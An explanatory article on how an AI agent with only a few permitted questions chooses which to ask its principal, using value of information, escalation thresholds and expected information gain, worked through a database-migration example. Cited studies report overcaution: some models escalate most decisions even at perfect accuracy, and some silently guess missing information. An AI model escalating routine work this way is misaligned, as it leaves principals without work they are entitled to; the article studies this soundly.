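# Choosing Which Few Questions to Ask a Principal Under a Tight Question Budget

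## The choice an agent faces when it may ask only a few questions

Question selection under a budget is the problem of deciding which few questions to ask someone who has no time to answer them all. Anyone who works on another person's behalf faces it, such as a builder whose client is away or a junior lawyer working for a busy partner. Much recent research concerns AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. The instructions seldom cover every choice that comes up. The agent can usually ask the person who wrote them, but doing so interrupts that person.

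The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that can answer its questions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses the word in nearly the same sense. An *open decision* is a choice the agent must make whose right answer depends on something the agent does not know. The *default* is what the agent does about an open decision if it does not ask, and the *stakes* are the loss from deciding wrongly. A *question budget* limits how many questions the agent may ask the principal during a task.

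Question budgets are tight because answering takes work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) studies tasks that run to dozens or hundreds of sequential actions and identifies three drawbacks to asking questions during them: questions interrupt the principal, may stall the work until a reply comes, and erode the principal's trust if there are too many. Anthropic asks its models to seek clarification where there is genuine ambiguity, but it also lists asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs among the habits that make a model annoying. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but an agent that has ten doubts and can ask only two questions still has to choose which two to ask.

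### What the agent can do about an open decision

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models a simple version of the choice. At each turn, the agent either clarifies, by asking the user a question, or commits, by ending the dialogue and taking a final action. An agent with tools and several hours of work ahead of it has five options for any open decision: ask, look the answer up, act on the default, act and accept correction, or postpone.

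Asking a question uses part of the budget and settles the matter if the principal knows the answer, while looking the answer up uses none of the budget. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Less, Ask Better* that the information an agent needs may be in the conversation, in a file or database its tools can reach, or only in the user's head. Only the last case calls for a question. Tools are good for finding facts but poor for finding out what the user wants. A shopping assistant can check that a larger size is in stock, but that does not establish that the customer wants to exchange for it.

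Acting on the default takes none of the principal's attention, and often it is right. Pu and colleagues deleted pieces of information from complete task descriptions and then ran agents on what remained. Of 233 altered versions of office tasks, 15 were harmless because the agents inferred the missing piece every time, while 146 led to failure in every trial. The researchers had favoured important pieces when choosing what to delete, so we can infer little about everyday gaps from these proportions. But agents do guess silently, and the principal may then never learn that there was a decision to make.

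An agent can also act first and let the principal object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the objection as a source of information, much like an answer. If corrections are easy to make, asking beforehand may have no advantage over acting now and fixing the result later. This approach suits a draft letter, but it depends on the principal noticing the mistake while it can still be corrected. In its specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", after which an objection is of little use. OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

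Postponing means leaving the decision open for now. Anthropic's developer documentation describes one way to do this. When Claude asks the user a question, the program normally pauses until the reply arrives, but if that may take too long, the developer can have the program exit and resume later from a saved session. An agent may also postpone a single step and finish everything that does not depend on the answer. Delay has drawbacks too, and a deadline can rule it out.

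### Which questions are candidates

A question is a candidate only if the principal has the answer and the agent cannot find it by other means. Zhang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to score each question from 0 to 10 on this basis, given the conversation before it. To score high, a question must ask for information that the task needs, that the user can supply, and that the agent cannot get from the conversation or its tools. The judge does not see the user's reply, which is fair because the agent had not seen it when it asked. Asking a shopper for an unstated size preference can score well. Asking for a price listed on the product page scores poorly, as does asking a customer to confirm an order when the account holds only one.

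The last of the four conditions is easy to forget. A manager who orders a piece of technical work may not know how an engineer configured the old system, and asking about it would then use up part of the question budget without getting an answer. Medicine has the same problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a clinician can fill a gap in knowledge about a case by asking the patient, ordering a test or running a study, and that these differ in cost and delay. Some gaps can't be filled with any available evidence. The agent then has to rely on a default, which it should choose carefully.

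### A cap on questions and a price per question

There are two ways to limit questions, and they lead to different behaviour. One is a hard cap, which sets a maximum number of questions. In *CONTRA* (2026), a method for clarifying programming requirements, the agent may ask at most *B* questions, and at each step it either asks another or stops. The other is a penalty for each question. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from each possible question's expected gain, and their agent stops asking when no question's expected gain exceeds the penalty.

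When each question carries a penalty but there is no cap on how many the agent may ask, it can judge each question on its own merits, provided the answers do not bear on one another. An agent with nine worthwhile questions will ask all nine. Under a cap, each question uses up budget that could go to another, so the agent may have to drop a good question for a better one. If there is a cap but no penalty, the agent loses nothing by using whatever budget remains after the best questions, so even a trifling question is worth asking.

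Many designs therefore use both a cap on questions and a penalty for each one. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues does this directly. Zhang and colleagues impose a cap and separately weigh the user's attention against success at the task. The agent need not use all its questions, but once it reaches the cap, the system refuses further optional questions and the agent continues without the answers. They tested caps of one to three questions in customer service, where agents without a cap asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Their tight budgets are therefore not far below what the agents would have asked anyway, though they are much more restrictive in the sessions with the most doubts.

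A cap also needs a rule about what counts. Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that the task's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a mandatory confirmation, but a message that adds any optional request counts against the budget. Because they count messages, an agent could pack five questions into one. To discourage this, they penalize messages more when they are hard to read, and their judge considers, among other things, whether a message asks for one answerable thing. Anthropic's question tool limits each call to one to four questions, with two to four answer options each. That restricts the size of a batch, whereas a question budget covers the whole task.

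### Missing information and ambiguous requests

A request can leave a decision open in two ways. It may be clear but lack necessary information. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can ask for the information a problem lacks, gives a simple example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The question is unambiguous, but it cannot be answered without knowing how many eggs she started with. A request may also have more than one reasonable reading, so that the agent does not know which one the principal meant.

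*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds both kinds of gap, ambiguity and missing information, into the same tasks. In one task, the complete version calls for an exact count of the lines in a file, the ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information names the file but not what to produce. Across 48 tasks and 20 pairings of a language model with the software that runs it, missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did, whether the gap was in the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent. The agents received no reply if they asked a question, so the comparison measures how much each kind of gap hurts an agent that must work without answers.

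One explanation is that ambiguity tends to be visible in a request, because the competing readings are there in its words. A missing fact leaves no trace, so a model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue this in their work on information seeking. Their argument is plausible, but Pu and colleagues found some evidence against it. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident and wrong assumption, because a vague phrase can pass for a specific one. Deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to recognise. It seems safest to say that an agent can miss either kind of gap, and that it cannot use its few questions well on decisions it has not noticed are open.

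### Belief, utility and expected loss

To choose between questions, an agent needs a way to compare its doubts, and decision theory supplies a simple one. A *belief* assigns a probability to each possibility about the principal's wishes or circumstances, and these probabilities add up to one. *Utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves the principal. A *loss* is how much less utility an outcome has than the right choice would have brought. The *expected loss* of an action is the average of its losses across all possible cases, weighted by the probability of each case.

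Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to London, which Dong and colleagues use as an example of a request that leaves out almost everything that matters. The figures that follow are invented. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the traveller just wanting the cheapest ticket and 0.2 to the traveller having a morning meeting. The cheapest flight lands in the afternoon, and missing the meeting would be a loss of 300. The early flight costs 50 more, which is wasted if there is no meeting. The expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60 for the cheapest flight and 0.8 × 50 = 40 for the early one. If the agent cannot ask, it should book the early flight, even though the traveller probably does not need it.

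The best default is the action with the lowest expected loss, which may differ from the most likely guess when one mistake is much worse than the other. Pu and colleagues use a rougher version of this reasoning to rank the gaps in a task. They multiply a score for how badly the task would suffer without a piece of information by a score for how hard that piece is to guess. An answer from the principal is useful to the extent that it lets the agent avoid expected loss, and the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting is its *value of information*.

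### A database move with four open decisions

A company has told its agent to move the customer database to a new server tonight and to email the customers about the move. The agent has read the instructions, searched the files it can reach, and found four decisions it cannot make with certainty. The probabilities are the agent's beliefs after that search. The losses are all in one unit, which could be dollars, and account for whatever the principal could still fix afterwards.

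| Open decision | What the agent believes | Loss from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Email recipients | The default list is wrong with probability 0.1 | 200 |
| Old copy of the database | The principal wants it deleted with probability 0.6, and kept with probability 0.4 | 10 for keeping it wrongly; 1,000 for deleting it wrongly |
| Time zone of the scheduled jobs | The default is wrong with probability 0.3 | 40 |
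| Date format | The default is wrong with probability 0.5 | 4 |

Three of the decisions already have a default. The agent has to work out its own default for the old copy, as with the flight, because one of the two possible mistakes is a hundred times as bad as the other.

A few assumptions simplify the arithmetic. The principal knows all four answers and gives them truthfully. Each question completely settles one decision, its answer reveals nothing about the others, and the agent may not combine two questions in one message. The move cannot wait until tomorrow. No rule requires the agent to get permission before deleting data. Many real systems have such a rule, and Zhang and colleagues do not count a mandatory confirmation against the question budget, but here the agent must use a question to find out about the old copy.

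The principal is about to leave for the evening and will answer two questions, with no penalty for asking either. The agent must decide which two to ask.

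## What an answer is worth

The agent that is moving the database can work out what each answer is worth before it asks. For example, its default time zone for the scheduled jobs is wrong with probability 0.3, and a wrong choice loses 40, so the expected loss without asking is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The agent can't predict the reply, but any reply will let it choose correctly, so the expected loss after asking is zero. The difference, 12, is the value of information (VoI), and the agent should give up at most 12 units to get the answer.

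To write this in general, let *U(a, s)* be the utility of action *a* when the facts, including the principal's wishes, are *s*. Let *P(s)* be the probability the agent gives to those facts. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that will learn *s* first can pick the best action for each case. The value of perfect information is the second amount minus the first:

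VoI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

The two terms differ only in when the agent learns, which is before it chooses in the first term and after it chooses in the second.

Many answers are imperfect, because the principal misremembers or replies to only part of the question. Suppose a question has several possible replies *r*. After each one, the agent revises its belief to *P(s | r)*, the probability of *s* given that reply, and then picks the best action. The value of imperfect information is:

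VoI = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to choose questions for a recommender system, which suggests products or films. The system shows a user a few items and asks which she likes best. One of the paper's models of the user allows for her sometimes picking an item that is not her favourite. The value of a question is how much it improves the system's top recommendation, averaged over her possible replies. With millions of items, checking every possible question this way takes far too long, so much of the paper is about avoiding that. An agent with four open decisions needs only a few multiplications to value its questions, once it has its probabilities and losses.

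The idea comes from statistics and business. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), made the value of information part of the economic analysis of sampling. Ronald Howard, in "Information Value Theory" (1966), calculated what a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid. The value of perfect information is therefore also called the value of clairvoyance.

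### Why a free answer cannot hurt

If asking a question imposes no burden, the VoI of its answer is never negative. Let *a\** be the action the agent would choose now. After any reply, the agent could still choose *a\**, so its best action then is at least as good as *a\** in expectation. This holds for every reply, so it also holds on average, and the expected utility of *a\** averaged over the replies is its expected utility today. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well by hearing the answer first, and strictly better if there is some chance that the answer will lead it to prefer another action.

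Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the clearest statement of this proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. He also finds versions in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics and in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The result concerns expectations, so a mistaken reply can still lead the agent into a loss it would have avoided by not asking.

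The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the facts or the options. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. The assumption can also fail when a reply is slow, if the chance to act passes while the agent waits. The proof also assumes that the agent will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, and that it knows it will. An agent that expects to misread the answer may have reason not to ask.

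Information can also make an option worse. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would prefer the novel unless she learned who the villain was. Reading a plot summary first would inform her choice but spoil the novel. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window, and looking is a bad idea even though it is free. Good's theorem also covers only a single decision-maker, because in negotiations and other games people may change their behaviour when they know that someone else has become better informed. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about facts that the act does not cause.

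None of these exceptions applies to the database move. Asking about the time zone does not change which time zone is right, and the agent can still move the database tonight. Asking uses up one of the two questions in the budget and nothing else.

### Ranking the four questions

Each reply in the example settles one decision completely, so the VoI of each question equals the expected loss of the best default.

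| Open decision | Best default | VoI | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email recipients | Use the default list | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 200 |
| Time zone | Use the default zone | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 40 |
| Old copy of the database | Keep it | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1,000 |
| Date format | Use the default format | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 |

For the old copy, the agent first has to find the better default. Deleting the copy has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, compared with 6 for keeping it, so the agent should keep it by default, even though the principal probably wants it gone.

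The agent should therefore ask about the email recipients and the time zone. Together, these two questions remove 32 of the 40 units of expected loss. An agent that ranked the decisions by their stakes would ask about the old copy first and the recipients second, and would remove only 26. The old copy ranks first because the possible loss is 1,000, but the agent can avoid that loss without asking anyone.

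This depends on the agent using the safe default. If it would otherwise delete the copy because that was the more likely guess, asking first would gain it 400 units. But it could gain 394 of those units without asking, by keeping the copy. An agent that compares questions before fixing its poor defaults will overvalue the questions those defaults apply to.

### Answers that would not change the action

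An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent does not know whether the customer records include payment details. If they do, sending them to the new server unencrypted could lose 10,000. But company policy requires encryption for all customer data, so the agent will encrypt the transfer whatever the principal says. The VoI is therefore zero, even though the stakes are ten times those of the old copy. It would be zero even if the agent were completely unsure about the payment details, which is one reason ranking questions by uncertainty also goes wrong. Vendrov and colleagues similarly point out that often only a little of what a system could learn about a user affects what it should recommend.

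High stakes justify a question when every available default is risky. Suppose the old server shuts down tonight and keeping the copy would mean renting storage, with a loss of 500 if the principal did not want it. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 500 = 300 from keeping the copy and 400 from deleting it. The question is now worth 300 and goes to the top of the list because the agent no longer has a default with a low expected loss, even though the loss from a wrong deletion and the agent's uncertainty are unchanged.

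### A principal who may be wrong

So far the principal has answered every question correctly, but a person on the way out of the door may get some wrong. To see the effect, suppose that each decision has two options, the principal is equally likely to answer wrongly whichever option is right, and, except for the old copy, the loss is the same whichever way the agent errs.

| Open decision | VoI if the principal is always right | Right 95% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
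|---|---|---|---|
| Email recipients | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Time zone | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Old copy of the database | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Date format | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The best question becomes worthless when the principal is right 90% of the time. The agent is already 90% sure of its list of recipients. The principal could say the list is wrong correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or mistakenly, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These are equally likely, so if the principal says the list is wrong, the agent gains nothing by switching. It would do better to ask about the time zone, which it is less sure of.

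The question about the old copy loses its value even sooner. If the principal is right 95% of the time, the chance before asking that they will mistakenly say to delete it is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Obeying a reply to delete therefore has an expected loss of 20, compared with 5.7 for keeping the copy anyway.

In these figures, a reply counts only as evidence, but a reply from someone with authority over the data is also an instruction. An agent that doubts it should ask for confirmation rather than quietly ignore it, and that would take a second question. Using one error rate for all questions is also unrealistic, because people are rarely wrong about their own simple preferences but may well be wrong about a technical detail such as the time zone.

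### The threshold for asking when each question has a price

If each question has a price, the agent needs to know whether an answer is worth paying for, and for a simple decision there is a neat rule. The agent can act on its best guess, which is right with probability *p*, or *escalate*, which means handing the decision to a person. A wrong action costs *W*, and asking costs *C*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. If the person always decides correctly, asking costs *C* and nothing else. The agent should therefore ask when *C* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*. Writing *R* for *W/C*, the cost of an error divided by the cost of asking, this becomes:

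escalate when *p* < 1 − 1/*R*

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure, and if an error is twenty times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. This rule is a special case of comparing VoI with the burden of asking, since (1 − *p*)*W* is the VoI of a perfect answer. C. K. Chow published a version in 1970 for pattern-recognition classifiers that may decline to classify.

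Suppose each question in the database move carries a penalty of 10 units. For the recipients, *R* is 20 and the threshold is 0.95. The agent is only 90% sure, so it should ask. For the time zone, *R* is 4 and the threshold is 0.75. The agent is 70% sure, so it should ask about that too. It should not ask about the date format, because even if it were certain to get the format wrong, it would lose only 4 units.

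The rule gives the wrong answer in the example of the old copy. The agent's best guess is that the principal wants the copy deleted, with probability 0.6, and a wrong deletion is a hundred times as bad as asking a question. The threshold is 0.99, so the agent would ask. But asking means a loss of 10, while simply keeping the copy has an expected loss of 6. The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the agent can only act on its best guess or ask. When there is also a cautious third option, the agent needs the full VoI calculation.

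The threshold for asking is lower when the answerer is less reliable. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand a problem to a stronger one partway through. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, then at its last opportunity the small model should hand over if its own chance of success is below *q* − 1/*R*. With a principal who is right 95% of the time and a price of 10, the thresholds for the recipients and the time zone fall to 0.90 and 0.70. These equal the agent's confidence in each, so asking either question would have the same expected value as not asking.

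### Testing language models against the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models follow this rule. The models had to predict human decisions recorded in four large datasets, each decision turned into a choice between two options: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate more highly. A fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a check.

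The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model first read a scenario and made a prediction. It then saw that prediction and decided whether to implement it or escalate. In most conditions the scenario came with a hint based on a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The hint gave the language model a stated accuracy, so the researchers could separate how it weighed risk from how well it judged its own ability. They ran 250 scenarios per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length before answering.

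All the models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how cautious they were. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, which acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. It was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, so they would escalate most decisions even with perfect accuracy. Size did not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. The prompts in this part did not say how to weigh errors against escalations, so no single threshold was correct, but a company that swapped one model for another could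 unintentionally end up with far more or far fewer escalations.

The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

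DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what would improve the decisions by bringing back the hints and telling two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so the right policy was to escalate whenever the chance of being correct was below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this policy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
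| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen3.5-9B's choices unless the model also had room to reason. Training it further on worked examples helped much more. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Across four sets of decisions and three ways of wording the costs, the trained model chose correctly every time in eleven of the twelve combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It made no errors on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

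The result is impressive, but the model was given two numbers that an agent usually lacks. When the researchers removed the hints, the trained model's score fell to about 84% on the two sets they checked. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one. The tests also covered only two-way choices with fixed costs and a human whose answer counted as correct. None of the models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026.

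A model that may say "I don't know" faces the same trade-off as one that may ask. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a scoring rule that deducts 1 point for declining and *K* = 1/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least *t*. This is the escalation threshold with *K* in place of *R*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated such thresholds to twelve versions of small open models and found that the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

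Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked them to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that frontier models, too, largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt for errors, and that training with penalties changed their behaviour. But Moon reports an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough to beat always abstaining at the two strictest settings. Together with the improvement in GPT-5-mini, this suggests that some models can use stated penalties or thresholds, especially when they reason first, but a developer cannot assume that a given model will.

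### When the numbers are guesses

The agent's probabilities and losses only need to be accurate enough to pick the right two questions. The agent has no record of similar evenings to show that its time zone is wrong 30% of the time, and the loss of 200 for emailing the wrong customers is a judgement. We can check how far each estimate would have to move, with the others held fixed, before the choice of questions changed.

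| Estimate | Value used | The best pair changes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients: probability that the default is wrong | 0.1 | below 0.03 |
| Recipients: loss | 200 | below 60 |
| Time zone: probability that the default is wrong | 0.3 | below 0.15 |
| Time zone: loss | 40 | below 20 |
| Old copy: loss from keeping it wrongly | 10 | above 20 |
| Old copy: loss from deleting it wrongly | 1,000 | no value changes it |
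| Old copy: probability that the principal wants it deleted | 0.6 | no value changes it |
| Date format: loss | 4 | above 24 |

Most of these margins are comfortable. The loss from a wrong deletion is the largest number in the example and perhaps the hardest to estimate, but its exact size does not matter. Whether it is 1,000 or a million, the agent keeps the copy and expects to lose 6. The probability that the principal wants the old copy deleted does not matter either. The VoI of asking about the copy is at most about 9.9, reached when the agent is 99% sure that the principal wants it deleted, and the VoI of asking about the time zone is 12.

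Several errors at once can do more damage than one. The time zone question is worth twice as much as the one about the old copy, so their order would reverse if the agent had overestimated the first and underestimated the second by a little over 40% each. Picking the wrong question near that point does little harm, because the two are worth almost the same. Errors that affect all the losses equally are harmless under a cap, because they don't change the ranking. They do matter when each question carries a penalty, because the agent then compares the VoI with a fixed amount.

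Overconfidence is a more serious problem. If the agent underestimated the chance of a wrong time zone by 15 percentage points, that question would no longer rank above the one about the old copy. Errors of this size are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 points. They also prove that, for an agent using the escalation threshold, a constant bias in its confidence in either direction raises the expected loss, and a larger bias raises it more. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on the excess loss, and argues that better-calibrated confidence helps more than a cleverer rule for when to hand over.

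In the database move, the estimate most worth checking is the smallest loss associated with the old copy. The agent believes that wrongly keeping the copy would mean a loss of only 10. If a contract required the company to destroy the old data tonight, that loss could be 500, and the question the agent left out would be worth 300.

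## Why the most informative question can be the wrong one

An agent that distrusts its own estimates of loss might prefer to choose questions without them. *Bayesian experimental design* does this by treating each question as an experiment. The agent needs a *prior*, its belief before asking, and a model of answers, which gives the probability of each reply under each hypothesis. From these it calculates how much uncertainty each question should remove, and it asks the one that should remove the most.

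The measure of uncertainty removed comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which derived it from Claude Shannon's work on information. Lindley applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent that is moving a database tonight has to make decisions, so choosing questions by this measure can lead it to ask the wrong ones.

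### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. If the possibilities have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* gives the example of a doctor who considers four diagnoses equally likely, which is an entropy of 2 bits. The patient then reports chest pain on exertion, which raises the probability of one diagnosis to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each. The entropy is now 1.36 bits, so the finding has provided 0.64 bits of information.

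Before asking, the agent does not know which reply it will get, so it averages over the replies. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG = H(s) − Σᵣ P(r) H(s | r)

The default time zone for the scheduled jobs is wrong with probability 0.3, so the entropy is 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) = 0.521 + 0.360 = 0.881 bits. A fully reliable answer leaves no uncertainty, so the expected information gain (EIG) is also 0.881 bits.

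If the principal is right only 90% of the time, they will say the default is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. That reply raises the probability of a wrong default to 0.27/0.34 = 0.79, leaving 0.73 bits of entropy. The opposite reply lowers it to 0.03/0.66 = 0.045, leaving 0.27 bits. The weighted average is about 0.43 bits, so the question removes a little over half of the uncertainty.

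Another way to calculate this, often easier for a language model, starts from the entropy of the reply, which is 0.925 bits here. If the agent already knew the right time zone, the reply would still have 0.469 bits of entropy, because the principal would still make a mistake one time in ten. Subtracting this from 0.925 gives the same result, 0.456 bits.

### The ranking turned upside down

With a principal who is always right, the EIG of each question in the database move is simply the entropy of the decision.

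| Open decision | EIG in bits | VoI |
|---|---|---|
| Date format | 1.00 | 2 |
| Old copy of the database | 0.97 | 6 |
| Time zone | 0.88 | 12 |
| Email recipients | 0.47 | 20 |

The two orders are exact opposites. An agent that maximized EIG would use its two questions to ask about the date format and the old copy, which would remove 8 of the 40 units of expected loss, while the best pair would remove 32.

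Entropy depends only on the probabilities. The date format ranks first because the agent has no idea which format the principal wants, even though choosing the wrong format loses only 4. If emailing the wrong customers lost 200,000 instead of 200, the EIG of asking about the recipients would still be 0.47 bits.

EIG also counts information that cannot improve the decision. When the principal is right 90% of the time, asking about the recipients has a VoI of zero but an EIG of 0.21 bits, because a reply that the list is right makes the agent more certain of what it was already going to do.

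### When the two criteria agree

If every mistake is equally bad, and each decision has two options that a reliable answer would settle, EIG and VoI produce the same ranking. Both are highest when the agent is split fifty-fifty and fall as it becomes more certain. If every wrong choice in the database move lost 10, the VoI would be 5 for the date format, 4 for the old copy, 3 for the time zone and 1 for the recipients.

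With more than two options, the decision with the most entropy may not be the best one to ask about, even if all errors are equally bad. Suppose one decision has two equally likely options, and another has one option at 60% and four at 10% each. The second has more entropy, 1.77 bits against 1. But the agent's best guess is wrong 50% of the time in the first and only 40% of the time in the second, so an answer about the first prevents more mistakes. *Changes in Utility as Information* explains that when the payoff depends only on whether a guess is right, the relevant measure is the probability of the most likely option rather than entropy, which is the right measure for a different task.

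In that task, the agent reports a probability for each possibility, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For the time zone, its best report without asking is 0.3 and 0.7, which has an expected score of −0.88. After a reliable answer, it can report certainty and score 0. The improvement of 0.88 is the question's EIG. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes in its account of the field that the expected improvement in this score equals the EIG for any question.

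Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that this task is less arbitrary than it looks, and a later essay of the same title explains the proof. Suppose that people do best by reporting their beliefs honestly, and that their score depends only on the probability they gave to what turns out to be true. If the score also meets a smoothness condition, it must be a constant times the logarithm of that probability, plus a term that does not depend on the report. That term cancels when we average over the replies, which leaves a multiple of the EIG.

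Expected information gain (EIG) measures the value of information to an agent whose only job is to report accurate beliefs. Bayesian experimental design does not require using EIG as the utility. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) defines the framework as choosing experiments by their expected utility, so an agent with losses to avoid can include those losses in the utility.

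### The case for leaving out the stakes

Bernardo argues for EIG on the grounds that scientists usually have no clear idea how useful their results will be. The same can be true of an agent that has just started working for someone. It may ask how the principal likes reports written, then use the answer in later tasks that nobody has thought of yet. It can't list the losses for those tasks in advance, but a more accurate belief about the principal's preferences is likely to help with many of the tasks.

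Choosing questions by EIG can also work better than choosing them by a VoI calculation that considers only the next question. Suppose the principal means one of 16 equally likely files, and only picking the right one counts. Asking "Is it this one?" about a single file raises the agent's chance of picking correctly from 1/16 to 1/8, and so does asking which half of the files it is in. The two questions have the same one-step VoI, but their EIGs are 0.34 bits and 1 bit. Four questions that each halve the remaining files are enough to identify the right one, whereas up to four questions about single files raise the chance of picking it to only 5/16. A VoI calculation that covered all four questions would also find the better plan, but it would take more computation.

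These arguments are weak for the database move. The agent knows roughly what goes wrong if it emails the wrong customers, and a rough estimate of that harm is much better than treating a misdirected email and an unwelcome date format as equally bad. EIG is a reasonable fallback when an agent cannot tell which mistakes matter more.

### Splitting a sample of solutions

To calculate EIG, an agent needs a list of what might be true, which a vague request does not provide. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the language model write the list itself. They represent the space of solutions by a sample of complete solutions, for example several programs that all fit the same instructions. Each round goes as follows:

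1. The model writes a set of candidate solutions that meet every requirement so far.
2. It writes a handful of candidate questions.
3. For each question, the model or an outside tool works out what answer each candidate solution implies.
4. The algorithm estimates each question's EIG from how the solutions divide among the answers.
5. The user answers the question with the highest EIG, and the answer becomes a new requirement.

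The method treats all candidates as equally likely and assumes that each implies exactly one answer, so the best yes-or-no question splits the sample most evenly. With 20 candidates, a ten-ten split provides 1 bit of information, while a question that singles out one candidate provides 0.29. Questions with more possible answers can provide more, and the extreme case is to list every solution and ask which is right. The researchers advise against this because the user would have to examine them all.

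They first tested the method on a ten-round version of 20 Questions in which the player has to identify an animal. In each round, the model listed 20 animals and wrote five questions, and another language model answered the chosen question. Over 15 target animals, choosing the question by expected information gain (EIG) led to better guesses than having the model write a single question or pick the best of its own five. The advantage was large for GPT-3.5-turbo and much smaller for the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

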